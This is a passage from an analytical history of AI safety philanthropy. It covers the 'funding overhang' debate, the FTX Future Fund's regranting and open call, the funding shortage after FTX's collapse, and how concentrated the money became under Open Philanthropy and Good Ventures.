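In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) objected that the term implies there is a correct amount of money, above which more is useless. He argued that extra money always does some good, though less and less, and preferred to say that the funding bar had moved. Ideally, donors would set that bar by looking at all the money and opportunities they expect over the coming decades.

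According to GiveWell's published figures, its bar (the cost-effectiveness of its marginal charity) was about ten times that of giving cash to poor people in 2015, seven times in 2021 and eight times in 2022. Todd had only an impression of the bar for longtermist work. He suggested that it might have been 10 units in 2015, dropped to 2, and risen to 3 by July 2022. On these figures, the last dollar at the low point still did a fifth as much good as in 2015. Todd thought that a twofold change in the bar rarely affects a decision but a fivefold or tenfold change can, so the fall from 10 to 2 gave some people a reason to change careers, while the rise to 3 was too small to do so.

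The drop is about what follows from Todd's other assumptions. He believed that returns were roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the money adds the same amount of value. The value of the last dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so a 4.6-fold increase in money lowers a bar of 10 to about 2.2. His figures are therefore consistent with one another, but this doesn't confirm them, because he never said what a unit was or which grants were at the bar.

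One reader, Vaidehi Agarwalla, saw a pattern of 80,000 Hours promoting an idea and later publishing a correction, as it had with earning to give and then "talent gaps". Todd replied that this time he didn't think anyone had taken the wrong career because of the term.

Cotton-Barratt defended the term the same day in *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022). He pictured a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money available to support them. When far more money than people arrives, extra money barely changes how much work gets done, while another capable person with a good project can usually find funding without displacing anyone. He thought longtermist work had been in this state for about three years, even as the funding bar moved. In the comments on Todd's post, he put the value of money for getting more work done now close to zero, but thought its overall value was far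 higher because donors could save it.

Matt Boyd, another commenter, compared the problem to buying medicines. A health agency ranks the medicines it has studied and pays for them in order until its budget runs out, so money left over at the end of the list would be an overhang. Todd replied that such a list has no end. After funding everything that produces 10 units per dollar, a funder can pay for whatever produces 1, then 0.1, and so on. Boyd accepted this in theory but said that in practice people have formally studied only a few projects, and a funder that reaches the end of the list should pay for more studies.

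Boyd's answer exposes a gap in Todd's new wording, since proposals above the bar can still go unread. Two funders could both have a bar of 3 units. If one has a long list of approved projects and no money left, another dollar produces at least 3 units this year. If the other has $1 billion in the bank and a queue of unread proposals, another dollar produces nothing until its staff catch up. Todd's alternative phrase, "less funding constrained and more constrained by X", covers this difference, but someone still has to identify X.

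For AI safety, nobody had published the kind of evidence that could have settled the 2019 debate. The claim of a surplus rested on donors' wealth and on the impressions of well-connected people like Todd and Cotton-Barratt. They were probably still right about the direction of change. Donors' wealth had grown much faster than the number of people who could spend it well, which made good founders and grantmakers more valuable whether or not there was a surplus.

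In 2021 Todd wrongly expected the overhang to last at least five years and probably ten. By August 2022 he estimated that committed capital had fallen by about half, while the FTX founders' new Future Fund was trying to give money away as fast as it could.

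## The FTX Future Fund's attempt to spend fast in 2022

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with a staff of four and a plan to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion if it found enough outstanding projects. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the Fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. They wanted to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI safety was one of about ten areas they supported, along with pandemic prevention, economic growth and effective altruism.

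A reader of the launch announcement asked what another fund would add if Open Philanthropy already had more money than projects in these areas. The Fund replied that it hoped its methods would start new projects, and it agreed with a commenter that extra grantmaking capacity would help too. But the Fund's team of four, with no specialist staff for any field, couldn't investigate $100 million of grants in the usual way. They decided to spend 2022 testing methods that might handle large sums without taking much of their time.

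### Three ways to find grants

The open call resembled an ordinary request for proposals. The Fund listed projects it wanted to see, kept the application form short, advertised on Twitter and gave people three weeks to apply. It hoped to attract founders from outside effective altruism, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about catastrophic risks but had not yet worked on them.

The FTX Future Fund gave regrantors budgets to make grants, looking for people who knew of promising projects that it would otherwise miss. It first invited 21, and by April it had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars to use within about six months. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether it later supported the same projects. It kept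 regrantors' names private. Commenters thought a public list would bring regrantors a flood of requests and make the system easier to game, though one admitted that secrecy carried a risk of nepotism.

The staff also made grants to projects they already knew about. They did not consider this an experiment, because Beckstead had done similar work at Open Philanthropy.

In about four months, the three channels produced 262 grants and investments worth around $132 million. The table's figures come from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), and the averages are calculated from them. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

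| Channel | Grants | Total | Average | $500,000 or more | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 14 ($15 million) | 15 ($5 million) |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 11 ($23 million) | 60 ($11 million) |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 16 ($71 million) | 1 ($5 million) |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 41 ($109 million) | 76 ($20 million) |

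The 41 largest grants were 16% of the total number but 83% of the money, while 119 grants of less than $50,000 totalled only $2 million. The Fund therefore passed its $100 million target mainly through large grants, and its staff chose the ones that made up about two thirds of that money. The staff gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which would use it to make further grants, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups.

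The staff had expected the best projects they funded themselves to be able to get money elsewhere. If they were right, more than half of the Fund's spending went to staff-led grants, where an extra dollar was least likely to make a difference. The new methods moved less money, but the Fund thought most of the regrants went to opportunities it wouldn't otherwise have known about.

AI safety depended much more on regrantors. They made 60 of the 76 AI grants and supplied over half the money. Their largest listed grant was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model. If the Fund counted this as an AI grant, the other 59 averaged about $100,000. They included $42,600 for Andi Peng's salary and computing time, and up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in AI safety for as many as 100 students. Regrantors also made more than 20 grants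 of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students, mainly for AI safety projects. The 76 AI grants totaled $20 million, half of what Todd estimated effective altruism spent on AI in all of 2019.

### The checks on each grant

*Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022) describes the Fund's review process in response to people who thought it approved almost anything. A typical grant started with a recommendation from a regrantor or staff member. A staff member then looked for warning signs, such as legal trouble, bad publicity, harm to the community or interference with another funder's work. Technical experts reviewed the proposal when needed. Another staff member had to endorse it, and someone gave a final, independent approval. The Fund rarely estimated costs and benefits in numbers, and did so mostly when staff disagreed about a large grant or a whole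 area.

Regrants went through a lighter review. The Fund checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest but largely trusted the regrantor on whether the project was good, and it usually approved the grant within 72 hours. One regrantor had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach soon had to answer an offer from a law firm. The Fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted the grant.

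The Fund didn't automatically approve recommendations, at least from people without their own budgets. One of them later reported that the Fund had accepted 11 of 21 recommendations, worth about a third of the money requested. The Fund's staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight. On that estimate, only about $6 million depended on trusting the regrantor's judgement of quality.

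The open call couldn't rely on personal knowledge in the same way. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and two people reviewed each one. If 16 people had shared this work equally, each would have read over 200 applications. The Fund decided most cases within roughly two weeks. At least two more experts looked at most of the proposals it eventually supported. More than a dozen outside advisers helped, and Beckstead specifically thanked people at Open Philanthropy, so some of the Fund's vetting capacity came from the funder it was supposed to complement.

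The Fund could not have investigated all its promising unfamiliar applicants in depth. Its first reviewers gave about 340 applications at least six points out of ten. At Habryka's estimate of five to ten extra hours per unfamiliar applicant, checking just those would have taken 1,700 to 3,400 hours, or 21 to 42 people working full time for two weeks. Regrantors can skip much of this work when they already know the applicant, but not when they fund people they don't know. This is the main reason to expect regranting to be faster without being careless.

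### Why the staff preferred regranting

The Fund supported 69 of the applications, or 4%. Beckstead and his colleagues thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected, and that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour of staff time. They could quickly reject most applications, because those had little to do with the Fund's goals, and approve a few obvious ones, but they spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

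The reviewers' scores suggest that some of this debate had little effect on the outcome. The Fund supported 18% of applications that scored six or more and 9% of those that scored four or more. These percentages imply that the top 340 or so applications produced about 61 grants, while the next 390 produced about five. If the borderline cases were mostly in that second group, the staff could have rejected nearly all of them at the start and lost very few grants. The figures don't show whether those grants were unusually good.

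The staff judged "value" themselves, but they also compared time per dollar, which is easier to measure. Beckstead and colleagues reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The two channels moved similar amounts, so the 168 regrants together must have taken less than 60% of the time spent on the 69 open-call grants. That is less than a quarter as much time per grant, even counting the work of setting up the programme.

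The comparison covers only the Fund's staff. A commenter asked whether it included the regrantors' hours, and nobody from the Fund answered. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that an open call probably takes much more of applicants' time, so a complete comparison would be hard. Regranting can also recreate the work it was meant to avoid. Clearer Thinking, which regranted some of the Fund's money, evaluated over 630 proposals to choose 37 finalists.

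The Fund set aside more than $100 million for its regranting trial, but regrantors had used only $31 million by mid-June, and more than half of them hadn't made any grants. A few used up their budgets and received more. Those who made no grants clearly had money available. They may have lacked time or good ideas, or perhaps didn't want to fund projects they considered weak.

The open call also tested Todd's belief that people able to lead very large projects were scarce. The Fund had asked for projects that could start small and later grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but some applicants requested that much at once. Few outside founders came forward with new projects, and most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already in effective altruism or the relevant fields. This fits Todd's view, but one commenter objected that three weeks was too short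 for someone with a full-time job and no connection to the movement to develop a serious plan. Another had followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but didn't hear of the Fund until after the deadline.

Despite these limits, the staff were more excited about regranting than about any other method. Manifund, which later started its own regranting programme, credits the Fund with pioneering the practice.

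### The argument over free spending

Many people in effective altruism had joined when money was short, and some found the change unsettling. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022) found little sign that the Fund had lowered its standards for its main grants, but suggested that it had become easier over the past year for an ordinary member of the movement to get $10,000. One commenter, who received money for both longtermist work and work on present-day problems, said the longtermist funders had encouraged faster growth even at a higher cost, while the others expected frugality.

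The best-known criticism came in April from Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. He thought most of the spending was probably justified but worried about how it looked. People kept asking him whether flights to conferences and weekend retreats for privileged students were the best use of charitable money. He feared the impression would drive away the kind of people the movement wanted.

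Rosenfeld also worried about how money affected people's judgement. A first-year student who could get pay and free travel for running a longtermist group had little reason to question longtermism, and he had met organisers who weren't convinced by it but went along because of the money. It is also hard to tell whether longtermist projects work, so mistakes could go unnoticed, and the movement would then depend heavily on a few grantmakers being right.

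This matters for vetting because applicants who know which beliefs attract grants have a reason to profess them, and the grantmaker then learns less from their applications. Another April post, later quoted in *Maybe this will sound impolite*, described people online saying they had got money by pretending to care about a cause. This is hearsay, and it's hard to say how common the behaviour was. But a fund that decides quickly has less time to check whether applicants are sincere.

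Others saw drawbacks in being too frugal. A commenter on Rosenfeld's post had once taken the movement's reluctance to pay for retreats and good salaries as a sign that members didn't take their own ideals seriously. Todd agreed that living cheaply had been a useful signal of altruism because it was hard to fake. But he wanted to replace it with other signals, such as giving away 10% of one's income, because frugality also put off people with families or little money.

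Beckstead answered some of these concerns in a May post. He accepted that moving too fast with too little oversight was a real danger, but said critics had misunderstood the Fund's process, partly because it had explained so little. He also wrote that the Fund had not done much community-building and was not the main funder of most of the spending under discussion. Seven weeks later, in the June figures, effective altruism was the Fund's largest area by value, at $34 million. Some of those grants may have been made after his post or for purposes other than community-building, but the total suggests that critics were right to ask about the Fund.

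Peter Wildeford, a researcher in the movement, noted that outsiders couldn't easily criticise grants the Fund hadn't yet disclosed. The Fund published lists of its public grants with the June update, which reduced this problem. Wildeford also asked whether it was wise to put FTX's name on the Fund, since a scandal at the company could damage effective altruism, but he got no answer.

### More than 1,600 rejections without feedback

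The Fund gave almost no rejected applicants a reason. One commenter, who worked with project leaders in the movement, said this harmed established organisations too, because their supporters could read a rejection by the biggest new funder as a verdict on the project's quality. Ferenc Huszár questioned how the Fund could claim to judge thousands of applications well in two weeks but find it impossible to say anything useful about them.

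Beckstead replied that individual feedback would have seriously reduced what his team could do that year. He didn't want to hire someone just for this task, since early hires shape an organisation, and existing staff would still have had to supervise the work. Badly worded comments might also bring public attacks or threats of legal action. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said he would rather have a 20% chance of funding without feedback than a 10% chance with it.

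Several critics asked for much less than individual feedback. One suggested a few standard replies, for example that a proposal was outside the Fund's scope, or that the reviewers had doubts about the team. John Maxwell said that at TripleByte, a company that screened programmers for employers, interviewers ticked boxes that added prewritten advice to an email, which took about 30 seconds per candidate. At that speed, 1,631 rejections would take about 14 hours, plus the time to write and check the standard texts. Wiblin agreed that a simple list of reasons would probably be fine, and Beckstead said the Fund might consider something similar in a later round.

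Even a short reason for a rejection could have increased the supply of good projects. An applicant told that the plan is too vague can improve it, and one told that the topic is out of scope can go to another funder. Without a reason, applicants have to guess, and staff may have to read the same weak proposal again.

### Errors of commission and omission

In May, MacAskill's *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* gave the fullest defence of spending more. He helped run the Fund but wrote in a personal capacity. He distinguished errors of commission, such as funding harmful projects or wasting money, from errors of omission, such as failing to support things that would have done a great deal of good. He took both seriously but thought errors of omission were more likely. He argued that people readily criticise organisations for their mistakes but rarely blame anyone for not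 founding an organisation that should exist.

He also estimated that a 5% annual return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang would bring in about $1.5 billion a year. If the Fund gave $300 million in 2022, $1.2 billion of that income would be left unspent.

To show why a funder might accept many failures, MacAskill imagined 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one reveals a project that could absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than grants that only just meet the funder's bar. Moving $100 million from grants at the bar to that project gains as much as spending another $20 million at the bar, and the 100 grants cost $10 million. The funder would break even if one grant in 200 succeeded, or if the successful project were 10% better than the bar.

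This is a good argument for small trials, but it leaves out harm. If five of the failed projects each did enough harm to cancel the good done by $2 million of ordinary grants, the $10 million gain would disappear. MacAskill discussed harmful projects elsewhere in the article and thought the movement was handling the risk fairly well, because funders talked to one another and people starting projects usually sought advice. He offered no data on how often grants had done harm.

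He also cited the open call's rejection rate of over 95% as a sign that getting money was still hard. A commenter on Beckstead's post pointed out that rejection rates depend on who applies. For example, a Walmart in Washington reportedly turned down 97.4% of job applicants in 2014. Most of the Fund's applications were off topic, so its 4% acceptance rate is weak evidence of how high the bar was for a serious AI safety proposal.

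MacAskill's example also requires the funder to find out which grant succeeded, and he imagined this happening after about two years. By June 2022 the Fund had only early impressions. Few regrants looked wasteful to Beckstead and colleagues, and the new founders looked impressive, but they said it was too soon to judge most of the work. They planned to start a systematic review of regranting in October and were developing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of all their grants.

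In July 2022, EA Funds, a separate funder, approved $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. The main evaluator later wrote in *Review of past grants* that they probably wouldn't make the grant again, because the developer had produced little of high quality and money had become less plentiful. The evaluator recalled that good opportunities had been extremely hard to find that summer. The grant suggests that abundant money had lowered the bar for at least some projects, though one risky grant can't show how the Future Fund's own choices turned out.

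Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, proposed better tests. The Fund could compare projects that scored just above its cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups should have been about equally promising. It could also approve some borderline grants at random, or use the partly random selection of regrantors to learn which kinds of grantmaker chose best. Each test required someone to assess the rejected projects as well as the funded ones a few years later. The Fund did not last long enough for that. FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than nine months after the Fund launched, and the Fund closed with it, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

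## The shortage after FTX collapsed, 2022 to 2024

AI safety's donors lost money twice in 2022. Stock market losses, much of them from Meta shares, cut Open Philanthropy's available assets by about half over the year, and by March 2024 it had regained about half of what it lost, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). FTX's bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 removed the other big funder.

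The market fall affected Open Philanthropy's global health giving first. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022 but gave $350 million. Its longtermist grants still grew that year. Until then, a lack of good projects had limited those grants more than a lack of money, so losing half its capital didn't immediately force Open Philanthropy to cut back on AI safety.

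FTX's collapse did more damage to expected future funding. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and without it, expected future funding for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Berger, like Todd, assumed roughly logarithmic returns, so he expected the marginal dollar to do more than twice as much good as before. Open Philanthropy still had billions, but it became choosier because any money it saved could now pay for good projects that it had expected FTX to support.

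### Promised grants and clawbacks

The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that the Fund would apparently be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Grantees with binding agreements could file claims as unsecured creditors, but nobody knew whether any money would be left for them.

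Grantees who had already received money might have to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can "claw back" some past payments and share them among the creditors. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel described the two main kinds of claim in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, in this case from about 11 August. A fraudulent conveyance claim can go back two years. It typically alleges that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach. It is harder to prove, but it can succeed even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A researcher paid in September was therefore exposed to both kinds of claim.

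The counsel thought the estate would probably ask the more recent grantees to repay some or all of their money. A commenter had heard from other lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to grantees. Another commenter pointed out that they could both be right, because a letter demanding repayment is easy to send even if the claim behind it is weak. Some organisations left money the Fund had already paid them unspent in case they had to return it.

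Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity whose projects included the Long-Term Future Fund, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. For most other American grantees, the risk of being sued by the estate ended in November 2024, when its two-year deadline passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes exceptions for anyone the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline. A commenter in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain.

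### Open Philanthropy's pause and its new bar

On 10 November, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and longtermist community-building. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it said it expected its bar for funding to rise because FTX's former grantees would now be competing for its money and its own capital had shrunk. It still honoured existing commitments and made some urgent grants, mostly small ones that seemed clearly good enough.

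Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had not received all the money they were promised or who wanted to set FTX money aside to return it. Its call for applications, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, did not promise them a special standard, but said staff would take the value of continuity into account. Staff aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks, but warned that it could take longer while they worked out the new bar. Open Philanthropy asked applicants for their old proposals and little new writing.

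One commenter suggested starting with the grants that the Future Fund's former staff were most enthusiastic about, which would have preserved some of the fund's vetting. Others thought FTX's approval was weak evidence of quality and preferred to give people three months of funding to help them move on. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, and it made other grants to affected organisations.

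The pause ended around the turn of the year. In January 2023 Karnofsky explained for Open Philanthropy how it had set the new bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and divided them into tiers. They then worked out how much they could spend each year without exhausting the available capital too soon. If the capital earns a real return *r*, the share *s* of the starting sum that a funder can spend each year for *T* years is

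*s* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*)

At a 5% return, this is about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50. Karnofsky and his colleagues compared these anchors with the cost of funding different numbers of tiers, and relied heavily on intuition for the final choice. Grantmakers would fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

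About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months, by value, would have passed outright, and another 30% might have. Karnofsky's best guess for the total was 55%. He stressed that the remaining 45% weren't bad grants, and he expected longtermist giving to stay flat or grow because so many good projects now had no other funder.

The new bar depended a lot on how long the money was meant to last. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate, which implies he planned to spend about 4% of the capital a year. One reader asked whether 20 to 50 years was too conservative when many people's forecasts for advanced AI had shortened. Under the formula, spending the money over ten years would mean spending 13% a year, about three times the planned rate. So although Open Philanthropy had less money than before, much of the shortage its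 applicants felt came from a decision about how quickly to spend it.

Open Philanthropy would still have needed people to evaluate the extra grants. Its giving for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff running those programmes only doubled. Berger concluded that he had hired too slowly and that the team had missed opportunities as interest in AI grew. For much of 2023, only one grantmaker there worked mainly on technical AI safety research, who held off on a broad call for proposals because there would have been no time to read them.

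### Approved projects without money

By the summer of 2023 the shortage was obvious at smaller funds. For years, grantmakers had told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, that they had money left after funding everything they found promising. In *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now* (2023), he wrote that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new programme funded mainly by Tallinn, had received far more promising applications than it could support. His account relied on casual conversations, and a commenter thought money had been short ever since FTX failed.

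The Long-Term Future Fund published better evidence. It received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It raised its bar at the end of 2022, and by its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. In July 2023 it had $992,870 in reserve, about a month's spending, so it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. If the mix of projects was the same as in early 2022, the Fund could now promptly pay for only about 43 of every 100 projects it would have supported then (0.72 × 0.60).

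Donors could see that these projects had passed evaluation and were waiting for money. In August, the fund and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism groups and services, appealed for donations. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch and calebp (2023) calculated how much money each fund needed for the next six months. Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

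| Next six months | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Grants at the current bar | $6.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Operating costs | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Donations already expected | $0.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Match on those donations | $1.4 million | $0.8 million |
| Shortfall | $4.1 million | $3.8 million |

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had just evaluated a batch of AI applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, wanted to support a third to a half of them, but the fund was on course to support a much smaller proportion. He thought the fund could use another $2–3 million. Habryka considered the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many would go to graduates of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, who needed money to continue the work they had started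 there. They couldn't wait long, and Habryka expected larger donors to arrive only later in the year. He was unsure about the value of giving the fund more than about $2 million.

Two weeks after the appeal, donations and matching had brought the Long-Term Future Fund about $3.3 million and the Infrastructure Fund $1.5 million. Linch wrote that neither fund was very short of money any more for the six months, although these sums covered only 53% and 30% of their planned budgets. The Long-Term Future Fund had used all its matching money by 21 December, according to EA Funds (2023).

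Many potential donors apparently did not know about the shortage. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, someone deciding between alignment research and earning to give describes asking several people for advice over about six months, none of whom mentioned that the field was short of money. Organisations had good reasons not to advertise their difficulties, but donors who thought the field still had a surplus had little incentive to give.

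The shortage was also intermittent. In November 2024, hbesceli (2024) reported in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* that the EA Infrastructure Fund had enough money for the applications it was getting. By May 2025 it needed more money again and had slightly raised its bar for grants, though one of its managers guessed in a notice from the fund that a typical applicant waited only about four weeks.

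### Funding by source

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first published in 2023, adds up grants for research on the risks of advanced AI. The table gives his figures as of January 2025, in millions of dollars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 figure includes Lightspeed Grants.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 13.2 |
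| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | 4 |
| Total | 80.3 | 80.8 |

In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave over $70 million. McAleese estimates that the Future Fund promised another $32 million between February and August, though it may not have paid all of it. That was more than Tallinn's fund gave in all of 2023. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary widely because it often records several years of support as one grant, so its drop in 2023 may look larger than it was.

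McAleese also estimates that AI companies spent about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million) on their own safety teams, and that academic funding came to about $11 million in 2023, mostly from a one-off government programme. Little of this could help an independent researcher whose FTX grant had disappeared. Most of these researchers depended on the three funders in the table, and Open Philanthropy also provided at least 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

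### People who arrived during the boom

FTX's funding disappeared within days, but many of the people it had attracted stayed. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought FTX's promises and low bar for funding had encouraged many people to enter the field. The commenter believed some of their projects shouldn't have been funded, but others were very good and had previously failed to get funding only because the applicants lacked connections or wrote poor proposals. When FTX failed, they all turned to the remaining funders.

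More applications raise the bar for everyone, even if the remaining funders give as much as before. Suppose a fund can pay for 20 equally expensive projects a month. With 35 applications it supports the best 57%, and with 90 it supports the best 22%. A project better than 60% of its competitors gets a grant in the first case but not in the second. If the fund also loses a quarter of its money, it can support only the best 17%. The example assumes that the newcomers are as good on average as earlier applicants. If they are weaker, the bar rises less, but Habryka thought the SERI MATS graduates were better than usual.

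The boom had also made each project more expensive. Habryka had set researchers' pay about 30% below what they could earn in industry, which helped the fund attract people with good alternatives. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether to cut pay substantially and accept losing some of them, so that the field could better withstand another shock. A commenter from FAR, an alignment research organisation, thought groups should cut office costs, bargain harder with suppliers and earn interest on their cash, since spending that made sense in the boom might no longer be justified.

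It's unclear how much of the extra competition came from FTX. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund had already doubled by 2022, when money was plentiful for most of the year. Some of the increase in 2023 probably came from former FTX grantees, and some from people who became worried about AI after ChatGPT came out. SERI MATS alone had 460 applicants for about 60 places that summer. The FTX boom added to growth that would have happened anyway, so the field would have needed more money in 2023 even if FTX had never existed.

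### Was the 2021 claim wrong?

The prediction that money would stay plentiful for years proved wrong. The funds Todd had counted as "committed" were far from guaranteed, and more than a third of his total was FTX money. Even readers who took his warning about a crash seriously might not have expected a fraud that wiped out the whole fortune and left grantees facing demands to return money they had already spent.

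Open Philanthropy's behaviour suggests that its bar for grants had dropped during the apparent surplus of 2021. It helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's large commitments made money look abundant, and Berger writes that the purchase would not have met the later bar. He regretted the damage to the movement's reputation, but didn't think that missing the new bar was a big problem in itself. He argued that a funder whose expected money has halved should find some old grants it would no longer make, because otherwise it was being too cautious before.

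People who changed careers because of the surplus were in a worse position than the funders, because a foundation can revise its bar in two months but learning to do alignment research may take years. The advice to move from earning to give into direct work was reasonable for people who would also clear the higher bar of 2023. For those just above the 2022 bar, whether it was good advice depended on FTX surviving. The FAR commenter still preferred a good hire to a new donor, but thought the choice had become much closer, and that high earners who were a weaker fit for direct work might now do more good by donating.

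Vetting remained slow throughout. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. But in mid-2023 the fund had approved projects that were still waiting for money. Another evaluator would mainly have lengthened that list, while another $1 million could have paid for some of the projects immediately. Open Philanthropy staff told one of Wentworth's commenters that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough. Another commenter objected that a funder raises its bar when money is the constraint. Both had a point, since the higher bar excluded some projects and the lack of staff delayed others that would have passed it.

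Open Philanthropy could have eased both shortages by giving the Long-Term Future Fund more money for projects its managers had already vetted. Instead it replaced its fixed grants with the capped match. The two organisations wanted to be more independent of each other, partly to protect their reputations, and the fund wanted to be able to disagree with its largest donor. Matching also assured other donors that their gifts wouldn't lead Open Philanthropy to give less. These aims were sensible, but pursuing them left good projects waiting for funding in the summer of 2023, when Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars and was looking for staff.

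Open Philanthropy decided to keep its higher bar and roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough good projects. It estimated that the number of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year. In March 2024 Berger expected to hire 10 to 15 people from a recruitment round that had begun the previous autumn, and hoped the team would finally catch up with the available opportunities.

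## What one dominant funder left unfunded, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to keep increasing its giving but to stop funding some kinds of work. It said publicly that the sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also had no plans to enter new causes soon. Each new area took its leaders' time and energy, and rapid growth had stretched them too thin. They wanted to fund fewer strategies and to believe more strongly in each. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and wrote that it was no reflection on the value of the grantees' work. The foundation thought it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

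After this, Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could investigate a project and judge it excellent, but be unable to fund it without finding another donor. Total funding for AI safety could rise from one year to the next while funding for some parts of the field fell sharply.

The statement did not list the sub-causes. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, gave his own list for AI safety in December 2024, after serving as one of twelve recommenders in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round. By his account, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

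- many think tanks that lean Republican, the Foundation for American Innovation among them
- what he called "post-alignment" causes, including digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and how to regulate explosive growth
- the rationality community, including the LessWrong forum, Lightcone, which runs it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety research group
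- outreach to high-school students, such as the organisation Non-Trivial

Todd also gave other reasons why Good Ventures did not fund some work, or funded it only in part. Many think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20, did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire for technical safety and was probably underfunding it. It had also judged some projects too weak to meet its bar, including most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of rational agents.

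Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety money. He guessed that organisations in many of the categories it avoided could get funding from only about 25% of the total. He also estimated that these organisations faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Organisations that Good Ventures supported often got 80% of their funding from it.

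Funding was still highly concentrated in 2025. The amounts in the *AI safety funder bulletin* for that year add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. The bulletin counts some money twice, and part of Coefficient Giving's total came from donors other than Good Ventures, so the percentage is approximate.

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) suggests testing for over-concentration by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He thinks nobody could for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. He has also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea, so its preferences can shape projects before anyone applies for a grant.

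### How the bar can jump in one category

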